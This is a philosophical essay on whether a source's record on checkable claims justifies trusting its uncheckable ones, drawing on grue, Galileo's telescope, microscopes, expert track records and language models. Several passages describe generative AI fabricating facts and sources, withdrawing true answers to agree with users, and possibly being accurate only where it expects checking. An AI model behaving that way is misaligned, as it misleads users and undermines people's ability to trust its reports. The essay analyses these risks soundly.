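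People who defend a source often say that it would have been right even if they hadn't checked. That is usually true, but it covers only the case of *no check*. It is a reason to trust the invoices that the auditor could have opened but didn't, and not a reason to trust an answer about the birds. To justify trusting that answer, the defender must show that the source would also have been right with *no possible check* and, if it can tell which of its claims won't be checked, with *no expected check*.

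A source can know nothing beyond its checked claims even though those claims would have been accurate if nobody had checked them. Suppose a student memorizes the answers to a hundred exam questions and knows nothing else about the subject. If the examiner had left out question 37, the student would still have known the answer to it. Israel Scheffler devised a similar case for emeralds by naming the examined stones one at a time and calling a thing grue if it is green and on the list of names, or blue and not on it. A green stone on that list would still have been grue if nobody had examined it. Thorn and Schurz (2024), in *Induction With and Without Natural Properties*, conclude from predicates of this sort that counterfactual independence may be necessary for projecting a predicate but cannot be sufficient. The examiner can guard against memorized answers by choosing questions independently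 of what the student has learned, so how the sample was chosen also matters.

### The dealer who also sells bets

Neth's shady broker shows a customer emeralds and sells bets on the colour of the next one. Suppose the broker has 1,000 stones, 300 green and 700 blue, and shows the customer 100 green ones. Each would still have been green if he had left it in the drawer, so the stones pass Jackson's test. But the customer would be foolish to bet heavily on green, because the broker chose those stones for their colour and will choose the next one too.

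John Moreland, who worked on the problem at about the same time as Jackson, had a condition that catches this. The textbook definition of a random sample requires every possible group of the same size to have an equal chance of being the sample, and hardly any real method achieves that. Moreland asked for less. A person's confidence that a thing is in the sample should be the same whether they know only that it is an F, or know that it is an F and also G:

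P(sampled | F) = P(sampled | F and G)

A stone from the dealer's stock has a 10% chance of being on show, but a green one has a 33% chance, so the condition fails. It also fails for grue. Someone who believes all emeralds are green believes only the sampled ones are grue, so if they learn that an emerald is grue, they can be sure it was sampled. Moreland allowed that a person with different beliefs about the sampling might be right to project grue instead.

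The same arithmetic applies to a source. Suppose the source in the earlier worked example makes 1,000 claims, and people can check 200 of them and do. Under uniform accuracy, 990 of its claims are true, including 198 of the checked ones. A true claim then has a 20% chance of being among the checked ones, the same as any other claim. Under restricted accuracy, 198 of the checked claims and 400 of the others are true, so a true claim has a 33% chance of being among the checked ones. Someone who thinks uniform accuracy is four times as likely as restricted accuracy would put the chance at 21.7%, which is above 20% only because they still have some doubt about uniform accuracy. Moreland's condition describes well what a trustworthy record needs, but a person has to settle most of the question about the source before knowing whether the condition holds.

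Selection can make a sample misleading even when no dealer is involved. In another of Neth's examples, green emeralds are lighter than blue ones and so tend to lie nearer the surface, where diggers reach them first. Similarly, the documents that make a claim checkable may also have informed the source. A conscientious historian will be more accurate about a medieval town's tax rolls than about its gossip, even if she takes great care over both.

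The customer can avoid a biased sample by drawing from the drawer at random. An auditor can test invoices this way, and an examiner can test answers to questions whose answers are known, but nobody can test uncheckable claims this way.

### Claims that no check could reach

Warren defends the counterfactual approach against its critics. He later developed the earlier accounts into a stricter condition, *robust independence*. Like Godfrey-Smith's condition, it concerns facts rather than beliefs, and it has two parts.

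*Methodological independence* requires that neither the group nor the distribution of the property within it would change if people applied their methods differently or not at all. If a survey screened for lung cancer with an X-ray machine that instantly caused it, the findings would be true of everyone in the sample but would not be evidence about anyone else. Grue violates this condition by definition, because whether an emerald is grue depends partly on whether anyone examines it.

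*Partition independence* requires that the sampling method could have reached every member of the group. For each member, there must be a situation in which people sample it and which is as much like the actual one as possible, apart from how they use the method. A remote possibility with different laws of physics doesn't count. Suppose geologists collect thousands of emeralds from all over North America and conclude that all emeralds are in North America. Each stone would have been there whether or not they had collected it, so methodological independence gives no clear objection. But the conclusion violates partition independence, because their method only ever draws from one side of a division in the group. Similarly, anyone who groups emeralds with roses and then samples only emeralds learns nothing about the colour of roses.

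"Claims made by this source" may be a group of that kind. Suppose the method is to pick a claim and establish its truth without relying on the source. People could then check any checkable claim by slightly changing how they use the method, such as by spending longer or opening different archives, so projecting the record to all the source's checkable claims meets partition independence. No such change would let them check a claim about the number of birds over Paris, because no archive holds that number. A situation in which one did would differ from ours in more than where people looked.

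The condition can be relaxed so that the method only has to reach the overwhelming majority of the group. Then one emerald lost in a black hole doesn't ruin a survey. This doesn't help here, because a whole class of claims is out of reach, and those are the claims in question.

The condition may look too strict, since people routinely reason about things they could not have sampled, such as emeralds on distant planets or tomorrow's sunrise. One reply is that such reasoning is not pure induction, which takes no account of why things have the property, but usually relies implicitly on inference to the best explanation (abduction). Another reply is that using the same method differently includes using it at another place or time, so pure induction does apply to distant emeralds.

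Someone might try the second reply on the birds, because a person could have stood on a tower in 1400 and counted them. But if the source learned its facts from documents, it might have read a record of that count, and its accuracy then would be no evidence of its accuracy in the actual world, where nobody counted. The check would have changed the source's answer, which breaks methodological independence. To avoid this, we would have to imagine a count that stayed hidden from the source and ask whether the source's answer would have matched it. That question is sensible, but answering it requires knowing how the source produces the number.

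### What the explanation has to supply

So an argument from a source's record to its uncheckable claims always needs more than induction: it needs an explanation of why the source has been accurate. This explanation is the model Sober asked for. It has to cover the uncheckable claims as well as fit the record, just as astronomers' explanations had to cover what they saw through telescopes.

A mercury thermometer at the bottom of a sealed shaft can meet this demand. Mercury expands steadily as it warms, which explains why the thermometer agreed with others at the surface. It also expands in the shaft, so if the temperature there is within the instrument's range, the reading is probably right. The eyewitness may have been accurate because she stood at the crossing in good light, which would explain what the camera confirmed and also apply to what happened out of its view. The bookkeeper's checked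 accounts could be accurate because he is always careful or because he is careful only where auditors look, and his record is equally likely either way. It could help to find out whether he knew which branches were on the list and whether he had anything to gain from false figures elsewhere.

In a 1976 passage that Warren quotes, Moreland distinguishes the question of whether to project a hypothesis in a given situation from the question of whether anybody would ever propose it as an explanation. People normally reject the grue hypothesis on the second question, whatever the evidence, because it would explain nothing. Restricted accuracy, however, would explain the bookkeeper's record rather well.

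A good explanation of a source's accuracy can also count against trusting some of its claims. If a historian is accurate because she reads documents carefully, her accuracy should extend to a document that has since burned, provided she read it first, but not to a number that no document ever contained. The tide table's height for 1750 and the source's count of birds are both uncheckable, but the formula covers the 1750 tide and nothing comparable covers the birds. Uniform accuracy and restricted accuracy therefore both look rather crude, since the process behind a source may apply to some of its uncheckable claims and not to others.

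### Whether the counterfactuals assume the answer

A critic can object that this argument begs the question, because someone who projects grue will hold that an examined green emerald would have been blue if nobody had examined it. If people who project green may appeal to their counterfactuals, people who project grue may appeal to this one. Warren considers two versions of the objection, one from Adina Roskies and one from Christopher Dorst, and argues that both fail.

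Roskies asks how anyone *knows* that the emerald would still have been green if nobody had looked at it. Warren answers that people know it from their general picture of the physical world, built up through long observation and explanation. On that picture, looking at a stone does not determine its colour. People didn't reach the picture by first rejecting grue, so he thinks using it to judge a newly invented word is not circular. He concedes that this background knowledge eventually needs its own account. He also thinks Roskies is now asking how we know the world is not radically different from what we suppose, which is a broader sceptical question than Goodman's.

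Dorst's odder form relies on the common philosophical practice of judging a counterfactual by the possible situations most similar to the actual one. Dorst suggests that a grue speaker would judge similarity differently, and would count a situation in which the stone is unexamined and blue as closer to ours than one in which it is unexamined and green. Warren replies that a person who used "similar" in this way would no longer mean what we mean by it, and that the practice would serve them badly anyway. Once the date in "grue" has passed, the grue reasoner predicts that the next emerald will be blue and then sees that it is green. The reasoner cannot deny this, because the two sides are assumed to agree about what colours they see.

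These replies are fairly convincing for emeralds but much weaker for sources. Someone who thinks a source would have been wrong if nobody could check it doesn't need a strange idea of similarity or a strange physics. They may share every general belief with the person who trusts the source and disagree only about how this source works. We can learn from general science what looking does to emeralds, but not what auditing does to a particular bookkeeper. The practical reply is also unavailable, because a person who relies on an uncheckable claim will never see it turn out wrong.

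Two other accounts try to use only facts about a person's evidence. Schramm (2014) holds in *Evidence, Hypothesis, and Grue* that accepting as evidence that an emerald is green already involves accepting that it would have been green if nobody had examined it. Otherwise the observation would show only that the stone is green when examined. Green evidence then confirms only green hypotheses, and grue evidence only grue ones. This prevents the same observation from supporting both, but it leaves open which evidence a person has. Of two people who see the bookkeeper's forty clean audits, one could accept that he is accurate and the other that he is accurate when he expects an audit, and each would find their own hypothesis confirmed.

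Freitag's *The Disjunctive Riddle and the Grue-Paradox* explains why some evidence can't be projected by looking at why we believe it. In one example, we draw 99 of the 100 balls in an urn and find them all plastic, but we know that the last one is wooden. Every ball drawn is therefore "plastic or radioactive". If we could project that to the last ball, we could conclude that it is radioactive. We can't, because we believe the drawn balls are "plastic or radioactive" only because they are plastic, and we already know that the last ball isn't. Grue can't be projected for a similar reason. Our evidence that a stone is grue rests on evidence that it is in the sample, and we know that the remaining stones are not.

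Thorn and Schurz object to Freitag's rule with the case of Tamara, whose sensor detects only whether things are grue. She doesn't know the date. She finds that her emeralds are all grue, then learns that she examined them before t, and works out that they are green. Her belief that they are green depends on knowing when she examined them, so under Freitag's rule she should project grue. But she has as much reason as anyone to expect more green emeralds. Thorn and Schurz conclude that the order in which a person acquires beliefs can't be what matters. They propose requiring random sampling and *domain stability*, which means that choosing a different sample would change only which things were in the sample, and nothing else about them.

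Freitag's rule gives the right result for the invented word "tralse", because we know that the checked claims are tralse only by knowing that they are checkable, which uncheckable claims are not. But a person who suspects the bookkeeper thinks that expecting an audit makes him careful, and that suspicion involves no invented word. Domain stability is roughly the right condition to ask for here, since it depends on whether his accuracy changes with what the auditors can see. Neth, who treats independence as a constraint on a person's prior probabilities, leaves open what grounds the belief that a property is independent of observation, and allows that there may be no objective grounds. This matters little for emeralds, because almost everybody shares the belief. It matters more for a source, because people who trust the source and people who doubt it disagree about whether its accuracy is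 independent of checking.

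## How has the same inference been defended for telescopes, microscopes and experts?

In 1610, Galileo pointed his telescope at Jupiter and saw points of light beside it, which he took to be moons. Astronomers disagreed about whether to trust the instrument, because the lights could have been artefacts of the telescope and nobody could go to Jupiter to find out. The telescope was easy to test on the ground. Galileo could point it at a distant building, and anyone who doubted what it showed could walk closer and look.

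His critics could accept all of these tests. Many of them followed Aristotle, who held that the heavens never change and are made of a different substance from the earth, so an instrument that was accurate about buildings might still be wrong about planets. Martin Horky, who attended a demonstration in Bologna that spring, wrote to the astronomer Johannes Kepler that the telescope worked wonderfully on earth but deceived people in the sky, where it made some single stars look double. He took the doubling as evidence of restricted accuracy.

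### The Galilean strategy

Philip Kitcher's essay *Real Realism* (2001) turns Galileo's answer into a general defence of belief in things nobody can observe. Kitcher is replying to an argument that he associates with the philosopher Bas van Fraassen: we should rely on a method only where we can check it independently, we can check only what we can observe, and so we should suspend judgement about the rest. Kitcher calls his reply the *Galilean strategy*. Magnus (2003), in *Success, Truth, and the Galilean Strategy*, reconstructs it for any method M:

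- M gives correct answers up to and along the vague boundary between matters that people can check independently of M and matters that they cannot.
- The prevailing reasons for thinking that this boundary affects M's reliability are mistaken.
- Therefore, M also gives correct answers on matters that people cannot check independently of M.

Galileo had evidence for both premises. People with ordinary eyesight could see through the telescope fine details that only sharp-eyed people could see unaided, both on the ground and, for some things, in the sky. He also catalogued changes in the supposedly unchanging heavens, which undermined the main reason for treating the sky as a special case.

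The premise about the boundary requires more than a good record. A source that people have checked only on easy questions doesn't meet it, because its accuracy might fade as checking gets harder. Tests along the boundary would reveal that kind of fading, but they can't reveal a loss of accuracy that begins exactly where checking stops. We would expect such a loss from a bookkeeper who knows which branches the auditors visit, but it would be bizarre in a telescope, since the lenses would have to respond to how good the best human eyes are.

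### Magnus's added premise

Kitcher's version of the argument requires only that nobody has a good reason to expect the method to fail on matters we cannot check. Magnus asks why the doubter should have to supply such a reason. An empiricist can demand a positive reason to expect the method to succeed on those matters, and Magnus sees no compelling reason to reject this demand. He therefore adds the premise that there is some significant positive reason to think the method's success on matters we can check generalises to matters we cannot.

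Jackson and Pargetter similarly required a reasonable belief in independence. This matters because someone who accepts both of Kitcher's premises may still have no idea whether uniform or restricted accuracy is more likely. They could infer more from the record only if they had a positive reason to expect uniform accuracy.

Kitcher would put the burden of proof on the doubter. He compares the boundary between the observable and the unobservable to the difference between Venice and London, which nobody thought could affect a telescope. Magnus replies that people had positive reasons for ignoring that difference, and weren't ignoring it merely because nobody could say why it should matter. They believed the laws of physics were the same in both cities, and they knew from experience that travelling does not seem to change how light behaves.

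Magnus seems right about this, and his demand doesn't amount to general scepticism. Hume's problem applies equally to the invoices that nobody has opened and to the birds over Paris. Magnus accepts that an empiricist can't appeal to it here and must show that the positive reason is missing specifically at the boundary.

For an instrument, Magnus finds a positive reason in its material. The microscope someone uses to read the date on a penny is the same object they use to look at a paramecium, a single-celled pond organism. If they change the lens, the new one may be made of the same glass, ground in the same way. Magnus also counts Galileo's effort to distribute telescopes as support for the added premise. People's observations with them became increasingly consistent, which suggested that similar causes lay behind what the telescopes showed on earth and in the sky.

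Kitcher uses the strategy to argue that successful scientific theories are true, or nearly so. People can sometimes observe later what a theory described earlier, and he thinks they will find that the successful theories were mostly the true ones. He counts only demanding kinds of success, such as accurate prediction where there is little room for error. Magnus grants that this may satisfy Kitcher's own premises, but argues that it doesn't satisfy the added premise. Theories aren't made of anything, so no shared material connects a successful theory of tides with a successful theory of electrons. Until someone gives another reason to treat successful theories as a single kind, an empiricist may refuse to generalise from one to another.

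"Sources with good records" is a class of the same sort. It includes both the tide table and the medium who gave correct maiden names, but the tide table's success is no evidence that the medium's messages are true.

### Grids, reflections and rainbows

Microscopes are a harder case than telescopes, because a person can in principle travel to a distant thing but cannot shrink to the size of a small one. In *Microscopes*, a chapter of his 1983 book on scientific experiment, Ian Hacking points out that people can shrink the thing instead. Biologists mount specimens on tiny metal grids with a letter in each square, so that they can find the same spot again. The manufacturer draws a large grid in pen and ink, reduces it photographically and deposits metal on the result. The finished grid is barely visible to the naked eye, but almost any microscope shows the same lettered squares that the manufacturer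 drew. Hacking thinks nobody can seriously doubt that the squares are there, since people made the grid that way.

Magnus extends this to a series of grids, the largest visible to everyone and the smallest invisible even to people with the sharpest eyesight. A microscope that showed all the visible grids correctly would be accurate up to and along the limit of eyesight, as the Galilean strategy requires.

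Hacking's single grid allows a test beyond that limit, but the test depends on trusting the process that shrank the grid. Hacking says people know this process is reliable because they can check its results with a microscope, which would be circular if there were only one kind of microscope. He avoids the circularity by noting that a dozen kinds, working on unrelated physical principles, all show the same grid.

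Hacking had met the same reasoning on his first visit to a laboratory. Electron microscopes had shown small dots in blood platelets, and his mentor, Richard Skaer, expected to prove that they were artefacts. But fluorescence microscopy, which uses light that the specimen re-emits, showed the same dots in the same lettered grid squares, and Skaer changed his mind within five minutes of examining the pictures. Hacking says it would be a preposterous coincidence if two almost unrelated physical processes kept producing identical artefacts. This is a strong argument, but it works by letting people check the dots without the electron microscope. It extends what can be checked, and supports claims that remain uncheckable only if the rest of the Galilean strategy does.

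Van Fraassen replies by contrasting microscope images with a tree's reflection in water, in a passage that Magnus quotes. Someone who sees the reflection can also look at the tree and find out how the tree, the reflection and their own position are related, which justifies calling the reflection a picture of the tree. Nobody can look at a paramecium without an instrument, so anyone who says that a microscope image is a picture of one is *postulating* the relation instead of gathering information about it. Van Fraassen also compares microscope images to rainbows, which everyone can see although there is no arch in the sky. In a passage quoted in *Constructive empiricism*, he concedes that we can think of a microscope image, unlike a rainbow, as an image of a real object with a similar structure. He considers this difference important but irrelevant to his point.

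Van Fraassen claims only that reason doesn't compel belief in paramecia, not that the belief is irrational. In his view, a person who would rather miss a truth than believe a falsehood may remain agnostic. Seager calls this reply to Hacking formally correct but fundamentally unsatisfying, which seems fair. The record doesn't compel belief in the relation between the image and the organism, but the record of examined emeralds doesn't compel belief that unexamined ones are green either. The reply gives no reason to expect the relation to fail.

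Van Fraassen wouldn't much mind if people came to trust optical microscopes, as long as they drew the line somewhere, perhaps at electron microscopes. Magnus thinks this line would fail, because people can compare the two instruments on features that both can show, and then apply the Galilean strategy again to the electron microscope.

Ghins (2024), in *Justifying scientific beliefs*, defends a similar chain of overlapping instruments, but limits it to properties that resemble something people can perceive. This includes extremely high speeds but excludes the "strangeness" that physicists attribute to some particles, which resembles nothing in experience. He also requires evidence of a causal link between what the instrument shows and the thing itself.

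A long chain can be weak even when each link is likely to hold. If ten links each hold independently with probability 0.95, the probability that they all hold is only about 0.6.

### The same glass in a different regime

Hacking's history of the microscope is a problem for Magnus's appeal to material. In 1800, the anatomist Xavier Bichat banned microscopes from his laboratory. Hacking thinks this was sensible because the instruments of the time mostly showed their own distortions. Even in the 1860s, scientists were debating whether the globules they saw in living tissue were real, and they turned out to be artefacts.

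People also wrongly assumed that a microscope, like a magnifying glass, simply bends light to enlarge what is there. In 1873, Ernst Abbe explained that when light meets very fine, closely spaced lines, most of it spreads out at angles (diffraction). The microscope forms its image by recombining the light that passes straight through with some of the spread light. If the lens doesn't collect enough of the spread light, the lines blur together, and more magnification doesn't separate them.

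An ordinary optical microscope could therefore pass every test on Magnus's series of grids, down to the limit of eyesight, and still fail on lines several hundred times finer. The glass would be the same throughout, but a different physical effect would determine the result. Using the same material is a reason to expect the same process, but only a weak one if other evidence suggests that the process changes. Magnus's claim is safest for things just beyond what his sharp-eyed friends can see, which is where he first makes it.

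### Experts and their records

A human source also produces every answer with the same brain, but that is no reason to trust a stranger's claims. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks what other evidence a novice can use when two supposed experts disagree. The novice can't assess the experts' claims directly, and often can't follow their arguments. Goldman considers several kinds of evidence and thinks that past track records may be the best.

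Goldman argues that novices can use track records to judge experts, because whether a statement is *esoteric* (beyond the novice's power to verify) depends on when and where the novice is. In 2000, few people could say whether there would be an eclipse of the sun in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in Santa Fe will be able to look up and check. Similarly, a car owner who can't tell which repair will work can see that the car runs after a mechanic has carried it out. This is Goldman's answer to the objection that a novice hardly needs an expert for statements the novice can check, and can't build a record from statements that only an expert can check.

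Someone who is repeatedly right about statements of this kind is probably not guessing, especially when each question has thousands of possible answers. The novice can infer that the person has a special fund of information and a method for applying it, without knowing what either is. Goldman defines an expert partly by the ability to apply such a fund and method to new questions, so the inference gives the novice some reason to believe the expert's next answer.

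This explains the expert's accuracy, and it can supply the positive reason that Magnus asks for. An astronomer's record on eclipses supports her date for an unrecorded one, just as the tide table's record supports the height it gives for 1750. Her record gives little support to her opinion about life in other galaxies, since she may not have formed that opinion by any method that the record shows to be reliable. In Goldman's account, the statements that make up the record all become checkable eventually, so a novice still has to judge whether the same fund and method also apply to statements that never become checkable.

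With people, it is also harder to show that the boundary between checked and unchecked claims makes no difference. They often know who can check them, and they may gain from being wrong. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of the reports sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A novice who knows of such a motive has a specific reason to expect an expert to be less accurate on claims that nobody checks.

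Agreement among experts helps only under a condition that Goldman derives from Bayes's theorem. Suppose X asserts a claim and Y agrees. Y's agreement is further evidence for the claim only if

P(Y agrees | X asserts it and it is true) > P(Y agrees | X asserts it and it is false)

If X asserts 90% of true claims and 10% of false ones, X's word multiplies the odds of a claim by 9. If Y is equally accurate and reaches the same conclusion independently, the two together multiply the odds by 81. If Y repeats whatever X says, the figure stays at 9, and adding more people like Y doesn't change it. Hacking's microscopes are easily independent enough because they work in unrelated ways. Two language models that learned from much the same text may not be, and their agreement about an uncheckable claim could be a shared mistake.

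### Whether an AI system is more like an instrument or an expert

The counterpart to Magnus's microscope lens in a language model is its *weights*, the numbers that are set in training and determine how the model responds. The weights are the same for every question, so if sameness of material were enough, 100 correct answers from them would be a positive reason to trust the model's answer about the birds over Paris.

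But the bookkeeper uses one brain for all sixty branches, and the same computer chip can run both a tide formula and a random number generator. Sameness of material is a good reason to trust unchecked results from something that does one job in one way, as a microscope more or less does. A language model may use different internal processes to answer different questions. It could reproduce one answer from a passage that appeared many times in its training text, calculate another, and assemble a third from phrases that usually follow questions of that sort. Research on the internal workings of models may be able to tell these processes apart, but knowing that the weights are the same is not enough to do so.

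A language model may also distinguish checkable questions from uncheckable ones, since the two kinds differ in subject and wording and its answers depend on both. Its accuracy could therefore drop sharply at the boundary between them, which would be bizarre in a telescope.

A telescope receives light from Jupiter, but a model that answers from its weights alone has no such contact with its subject, even when it is accurate. Hacking makes this kind of contact his test for whether people see with a microscope. He requires the image to result from a direct interaction between the specimen and the light or other radiation. If he studies a cell and later paints an accurate picture of it on a screen, someone who looks at the picture is looking only at a drawing. The model is in a similar position to the painter because it works from earlier text. A painter who has studied the cell can paint it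 correctly, and a model that has learned how to calculate eclipses can be right about one that nobody recorded. But for the birds over Paris, the model had nothing to learn from. A model that searches documents or takes measurements before it answers has more contact with its subject, but mostly where people could do the same themselves.

For this inference, an AI system seems closer to an expert than to an instrument, because a user has to ask what method produces each kind of answer.

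### Reliable, but perhaps not to be trusted

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, considers comparing generative AI to instruments and to experts, and argues that neither comparison justifies trusting it. Trusting a person or an object means relying on them to produce an outcome, but trusting a person involves more. His example is a slapdash tax adviser whose work is good because his boss regularly audits it. A client can rely on this adviser without trusting him. A record of audited work likewise supports reliance but not trust.

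Pritchard holds that a trustworthy informant must at least present what they believe to be true. He thinks generative AI doesn't understand the sentences it produces, so it has no beliefs to present and can't be a candidate for this kind of trust. He acknowledges that some researchers disagree about whether it understands them.

Pritchard grants that generative AI is generally reliable, meaning that its answers are very likely to be accurate, but argues that trustworthiness requires *safety*, meaning that the outcome could not easily have failed to occur. A parachute that opens 99% of the time is reliable, but if a design flaw brings it close to failing on every jump, it isn't safe and nobody should trust it.

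He holds that knowledge also requires safety. Someone who concludes from the long odds that their lottery ticket has lost is very probably right, but doesn't know it, because they would have been wrong if the balls had fallen slightly differently. Someone who reads the result in a respected newspaper does know, because such newspapers take care to print the right numbers.

Pritchard argues that generative AI is unsafe because it tends to fabricate facts and sources. He attributes this to indifference to truth, since the systems usually withdraw a fabrication as soon as a user points it out. The withdrawals are rather weak evidence of indifference, because a system that had learned to agree with its users might withdraw a true answer just as readily. The fabrications are better evidence that the systems are unsafe, because they show that fluent, confident answers can be false without warning.

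One reply to Pritchard is that reliability could imply safety if it is understood as more than a statistical frequency. Pritchard cites Palermos, who argued this in 2015. He is sceptical, and says that the argument doesn't apply to the purely statistical sense he uses. Still, it suggests a more specific objection, that the same system can be safe on some questions and unsafe on others. If a model would give the right capital of France however a user worded the question, and would have done so had training gone slightly differently, that answer is safe, even if the model invents a reference in the next sentence. Pritchard's conclusion about generative AI as a whole would then be too broad, just as a verdict on a thermometer would be if it ignored the instrument's working range. A user who can't tell which kind of question they have asked may still lack knowledge, but that is a problem with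 their evidence about the source, and better evidence could solve it.

People also act reasonably on claims they don't know in Pritchard's sense. Spending a lottery prize before the draw would be foolish, even though nobody knows at that point that their ticket will lose. For many decisions, the probability that an answer is right matters more than whether believing it would count as knowledge.

Pritchard thinks people can still gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they look for errors and find independent support for what it tells them. Nobody can do this for an uncheckable claim. He concedes that these systems are generally reliable, but that concession has to rest on answers that somebody could check. Extending it to the other answers assumes that the systems are equally accurate on those, so a user can't rely on his concession to conclude that an answer about the number of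 birds is highly probable.

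## Is accuracy everywhere the simpler hypothesis?

Many people trust a source about the birds over Paris without having a theory of how it works. They find it more natural to believe that the source is accurate everywhere than that it is accurate up to some boundary and arbitrary beyond it. The boundary seems to be a complication that isn't needed to explain the record. People react similarly to grue, and philosophers have tried to justify that reaction. Some argue that only certain predicates match real divisions in the world, and others try to measure how simple a hypothesis is.

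### Whether "accurate" names a kind

Speaks (2006), in *Goodman's new riddle of induction*, groups the objections to "grue" under three headings: reference to time and place, the way the word is defined, and the unnaturalness of the property. Carnap made the first objection, but it doesn't apply to sources, because restricted accuracy mentions no date, place or particular thing. Carnap could reply that a checkable claim is one that *people* can check, which refers to one species with one set of archives. But we could define it instead as one that could be checked by any observer who comes after the event and doesn't rely on the source, and the hypothesis would divide the claims in almost the same way. The second objection fails because "true" looks as contrived as "tralse" when we define it in the rival vocabulary, which leaves only the objection about naturalness.

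Quine (1969), in *Natural Kinds*, connected grue with Carl Hempel's raven puzzle. A black raven is evidence that all ravens are black. But "all ravens are black" is equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens", and a green leaf is a non-black non-raven, so a green leaf should also be evidence that all ravens are black. Quine answered that ravens form a kind and non-ravens don't. Leaves, teacups and clouds are alike only in not being ravens, so a discovery about one is no guide to the rest. He attributed our ability to tell the difference to an innate flair for natural kinds.

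The uncheckable claims are as mixed as the non-ravens. They concern the birds over Paris, a drowned sailor's last thought and this morning's weather on a planet in another galaxy, and they have nothing in common except that nobody can check them. This variety doesn't count against restricted accuracy, since a person's ignorance of these subjects needn't have a single cause.

Assuming uniform accuracy means applying the word "accurate" across the same mixed collection, which is safe only if accuracy is one thing wherever it occurs. Muhammad Ali Khalidi, a philosopher who writes on natural kinds, describes scientists as revising their categories until the members share properties that are important, projectible and useful in explanations. Jade failed this test because jewellers used the word for two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite. Someone who had weighed a hundred pieces of jadeite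 might conclude that all jade is more than 3.2 times as dense as water, but nephrite is only about 3 times as dense.

An almanac's accuracy may be like jade, which is one name for two different minerals. The almanac's tide heights come from a formula, its saints' days from a church calendar and its frost dates from farmers' notebooks. All of them may be accurate, but a hundred correct tide heights are weak evidence that the frost dates are correct. The two share an editor, and a careful editor makes every page more trustworthy. But if her care consists of checking claims, it can't extend to a claim that nobody can check.

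Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, bases the inference about emeralds on a background fact, much as Sober does. Norton's fact is that gems of one type generally share their physical properties. Norton holds that every induction depends on a local fact of this sort, and that no universal scheme of inference exists. The corresponding fact about sources would be that a source accurate on one subject is generally accurate on others. That generalisation is weak, since a surgeon who is reliable about surgery may be unreliable about wine.

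### Patterns that have no name

Quine attributed the innate flair to people, and an AI system may sort the world differently. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* describes this in neural networks, programs made of many connected units whose connection strengths are set by training. One network correctly labelled a photograph of a panda. After researchers altered the image in a way people can't see, the network labelled it a gibbon, with 99.3% confidence.

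In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues found that such networks use patterns that predict what a picture shows, although people can't see these patterns and have no names for them. Researchers had at first suspected that the networks had memorised accidental noise in their training images. But networks that Ilyas and colleagues trained only on images altered in this way classified ordinary images well. When they removed from the training images the features that people can't recognise, the resulting networks were harder to fool but less accurate on ordinary pictures.

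As the paper points out, the fact that our sense of similarity helped our ancestors doesn't show that less natural predicates can't be projected too. Quine himself expected mature sciences to give up intuitive similarity bit by bit. "Accurate" is also a human word, and the regularity behind a network's record could be a property that nobody has named and that coincides with truth on everything people have checked. That property might look as strange to us as grue does and still be simple for the network.

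A useful pattern can also be an *artefact*, which is neither random noise nor a feature of the thing under study. Lens flare in a photograph helps to locate the sun, but the lens shapes the flare. The paper's author used to get a migraine aura, a jagged disturbance of vision, when he cycled through a particular German forest with sunlight flickering between the trees. He had auras nowhere else in Germany, so during his stay there an aura always meant he was in the forest, though it was not a feature of the forest. A network could similarly learn that sentences in the style of a reference book tend to be true. That would work well on checkable claims, since people check them in reference books, but a made-up sentence about medieval birds could have the same style.

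### Counting bits

Even among hypotheses stated in human words, naturalness could not rule out every bad one. Scorzato points out that someone can build an absurd theory entirely out of natural kinds by adding a long list of exceptions to a crude law. "This source is right, except about what nobody can check" contains only ordinary words. If anything is wrong with it, the fault lies in the exception, so we need some way to count exceptions against a hypothesis.

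Description length is one way. We write each hypothesis in a fixed code and count the bits, where one bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. If L(h) is the length of the shortest description of a hypothesis h, we give h a prior probability proportional to 2^(−L(h)), so that each extra bit halves it. The prior odds between uniform accuracy (U) and restricted accuracy (R) are then

P(U) / P(R) = 2^(L(R) − L(U))

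The difference in the exponent is the number of bits needed to state the boundary. Two bits can pick out one boundary among four, and ten bits one among 1,024. The table uses the accuracy figures from the earlier worked example, 99% and 50%.

| Bits needed to state the boundary | Prior odds for uniform accuracy | Highest probability that checking can give an uncheckable claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 to 1 | 0.827 |
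| 2 | 4 to 1 | 0.892 |
| 5 | 32 to 1 | 0.975 |
| 10 | 1,024 to 1 | 0.990 |

The 4-to-1 odds in that example therefore correspond to a boundary that takes two bits to specify. If the boundary took ten bits, the worry about restricted accuracy would almost disappear, so the conclusion depends heavily on the bit count.

The penalty also applies to each boundary separately, so someone can be right to dismiss each particular exception and still have good reason to expect one. Suppose there are 1,024 possible boundaries, each with its own ten-bit label, and the record fits all of them. Each is 1,024 times less probable than uniform accuracy, but together they are exactly as probable. If half of them leave the birds on the wrong side, checking can raise the probability that the source's number is right to at most about 0.87.

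The bit count also depends on the language in which the hypotheses are written. English has the word "checkable", so it can state the boundary briefly. A speaker of a language without that word would have to describe archives, instruments and witnesses at length. A mathematical result partly limits this dependence. For any two general-purpose programming languages, there is a fixed number c such that the lengths of the shortest descriptions of any object in the two languages differ by at most c bits, because a program of that length can translate one language into the other. The choice of language, and with it the grue problem, therefore seems to matter little when hypotheses run to millions of bits. It can still matter here, because the boundary around checkable claims takes perhaps two bits or ten, and a translating program could easily be longer than that.

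Norton argues against letting vocabulary settle the matter at all. When two descriptions of everything match perfectly, sentence for sentence, he takes them to state the same facts in different words, unless some fact outside both separates them. In his example, everything in the universe doubles in size overnight, every process takes twice as long, and every mass halves. If we leave gravity aside, no measurement could reveal the change. Judged by the old units, the light from an emerald would have dropped from green to infrared, but every instrument would have changed to match. Norton concludes that the two descriptions are almost certainly of one world, in different units. Uniform and restricted accuracy, by contrast, disagree about whether the source's number matches the birds that were there. If one of them is more probable, it has to be because of some further fact about the birds or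 the source, not the length of a word.

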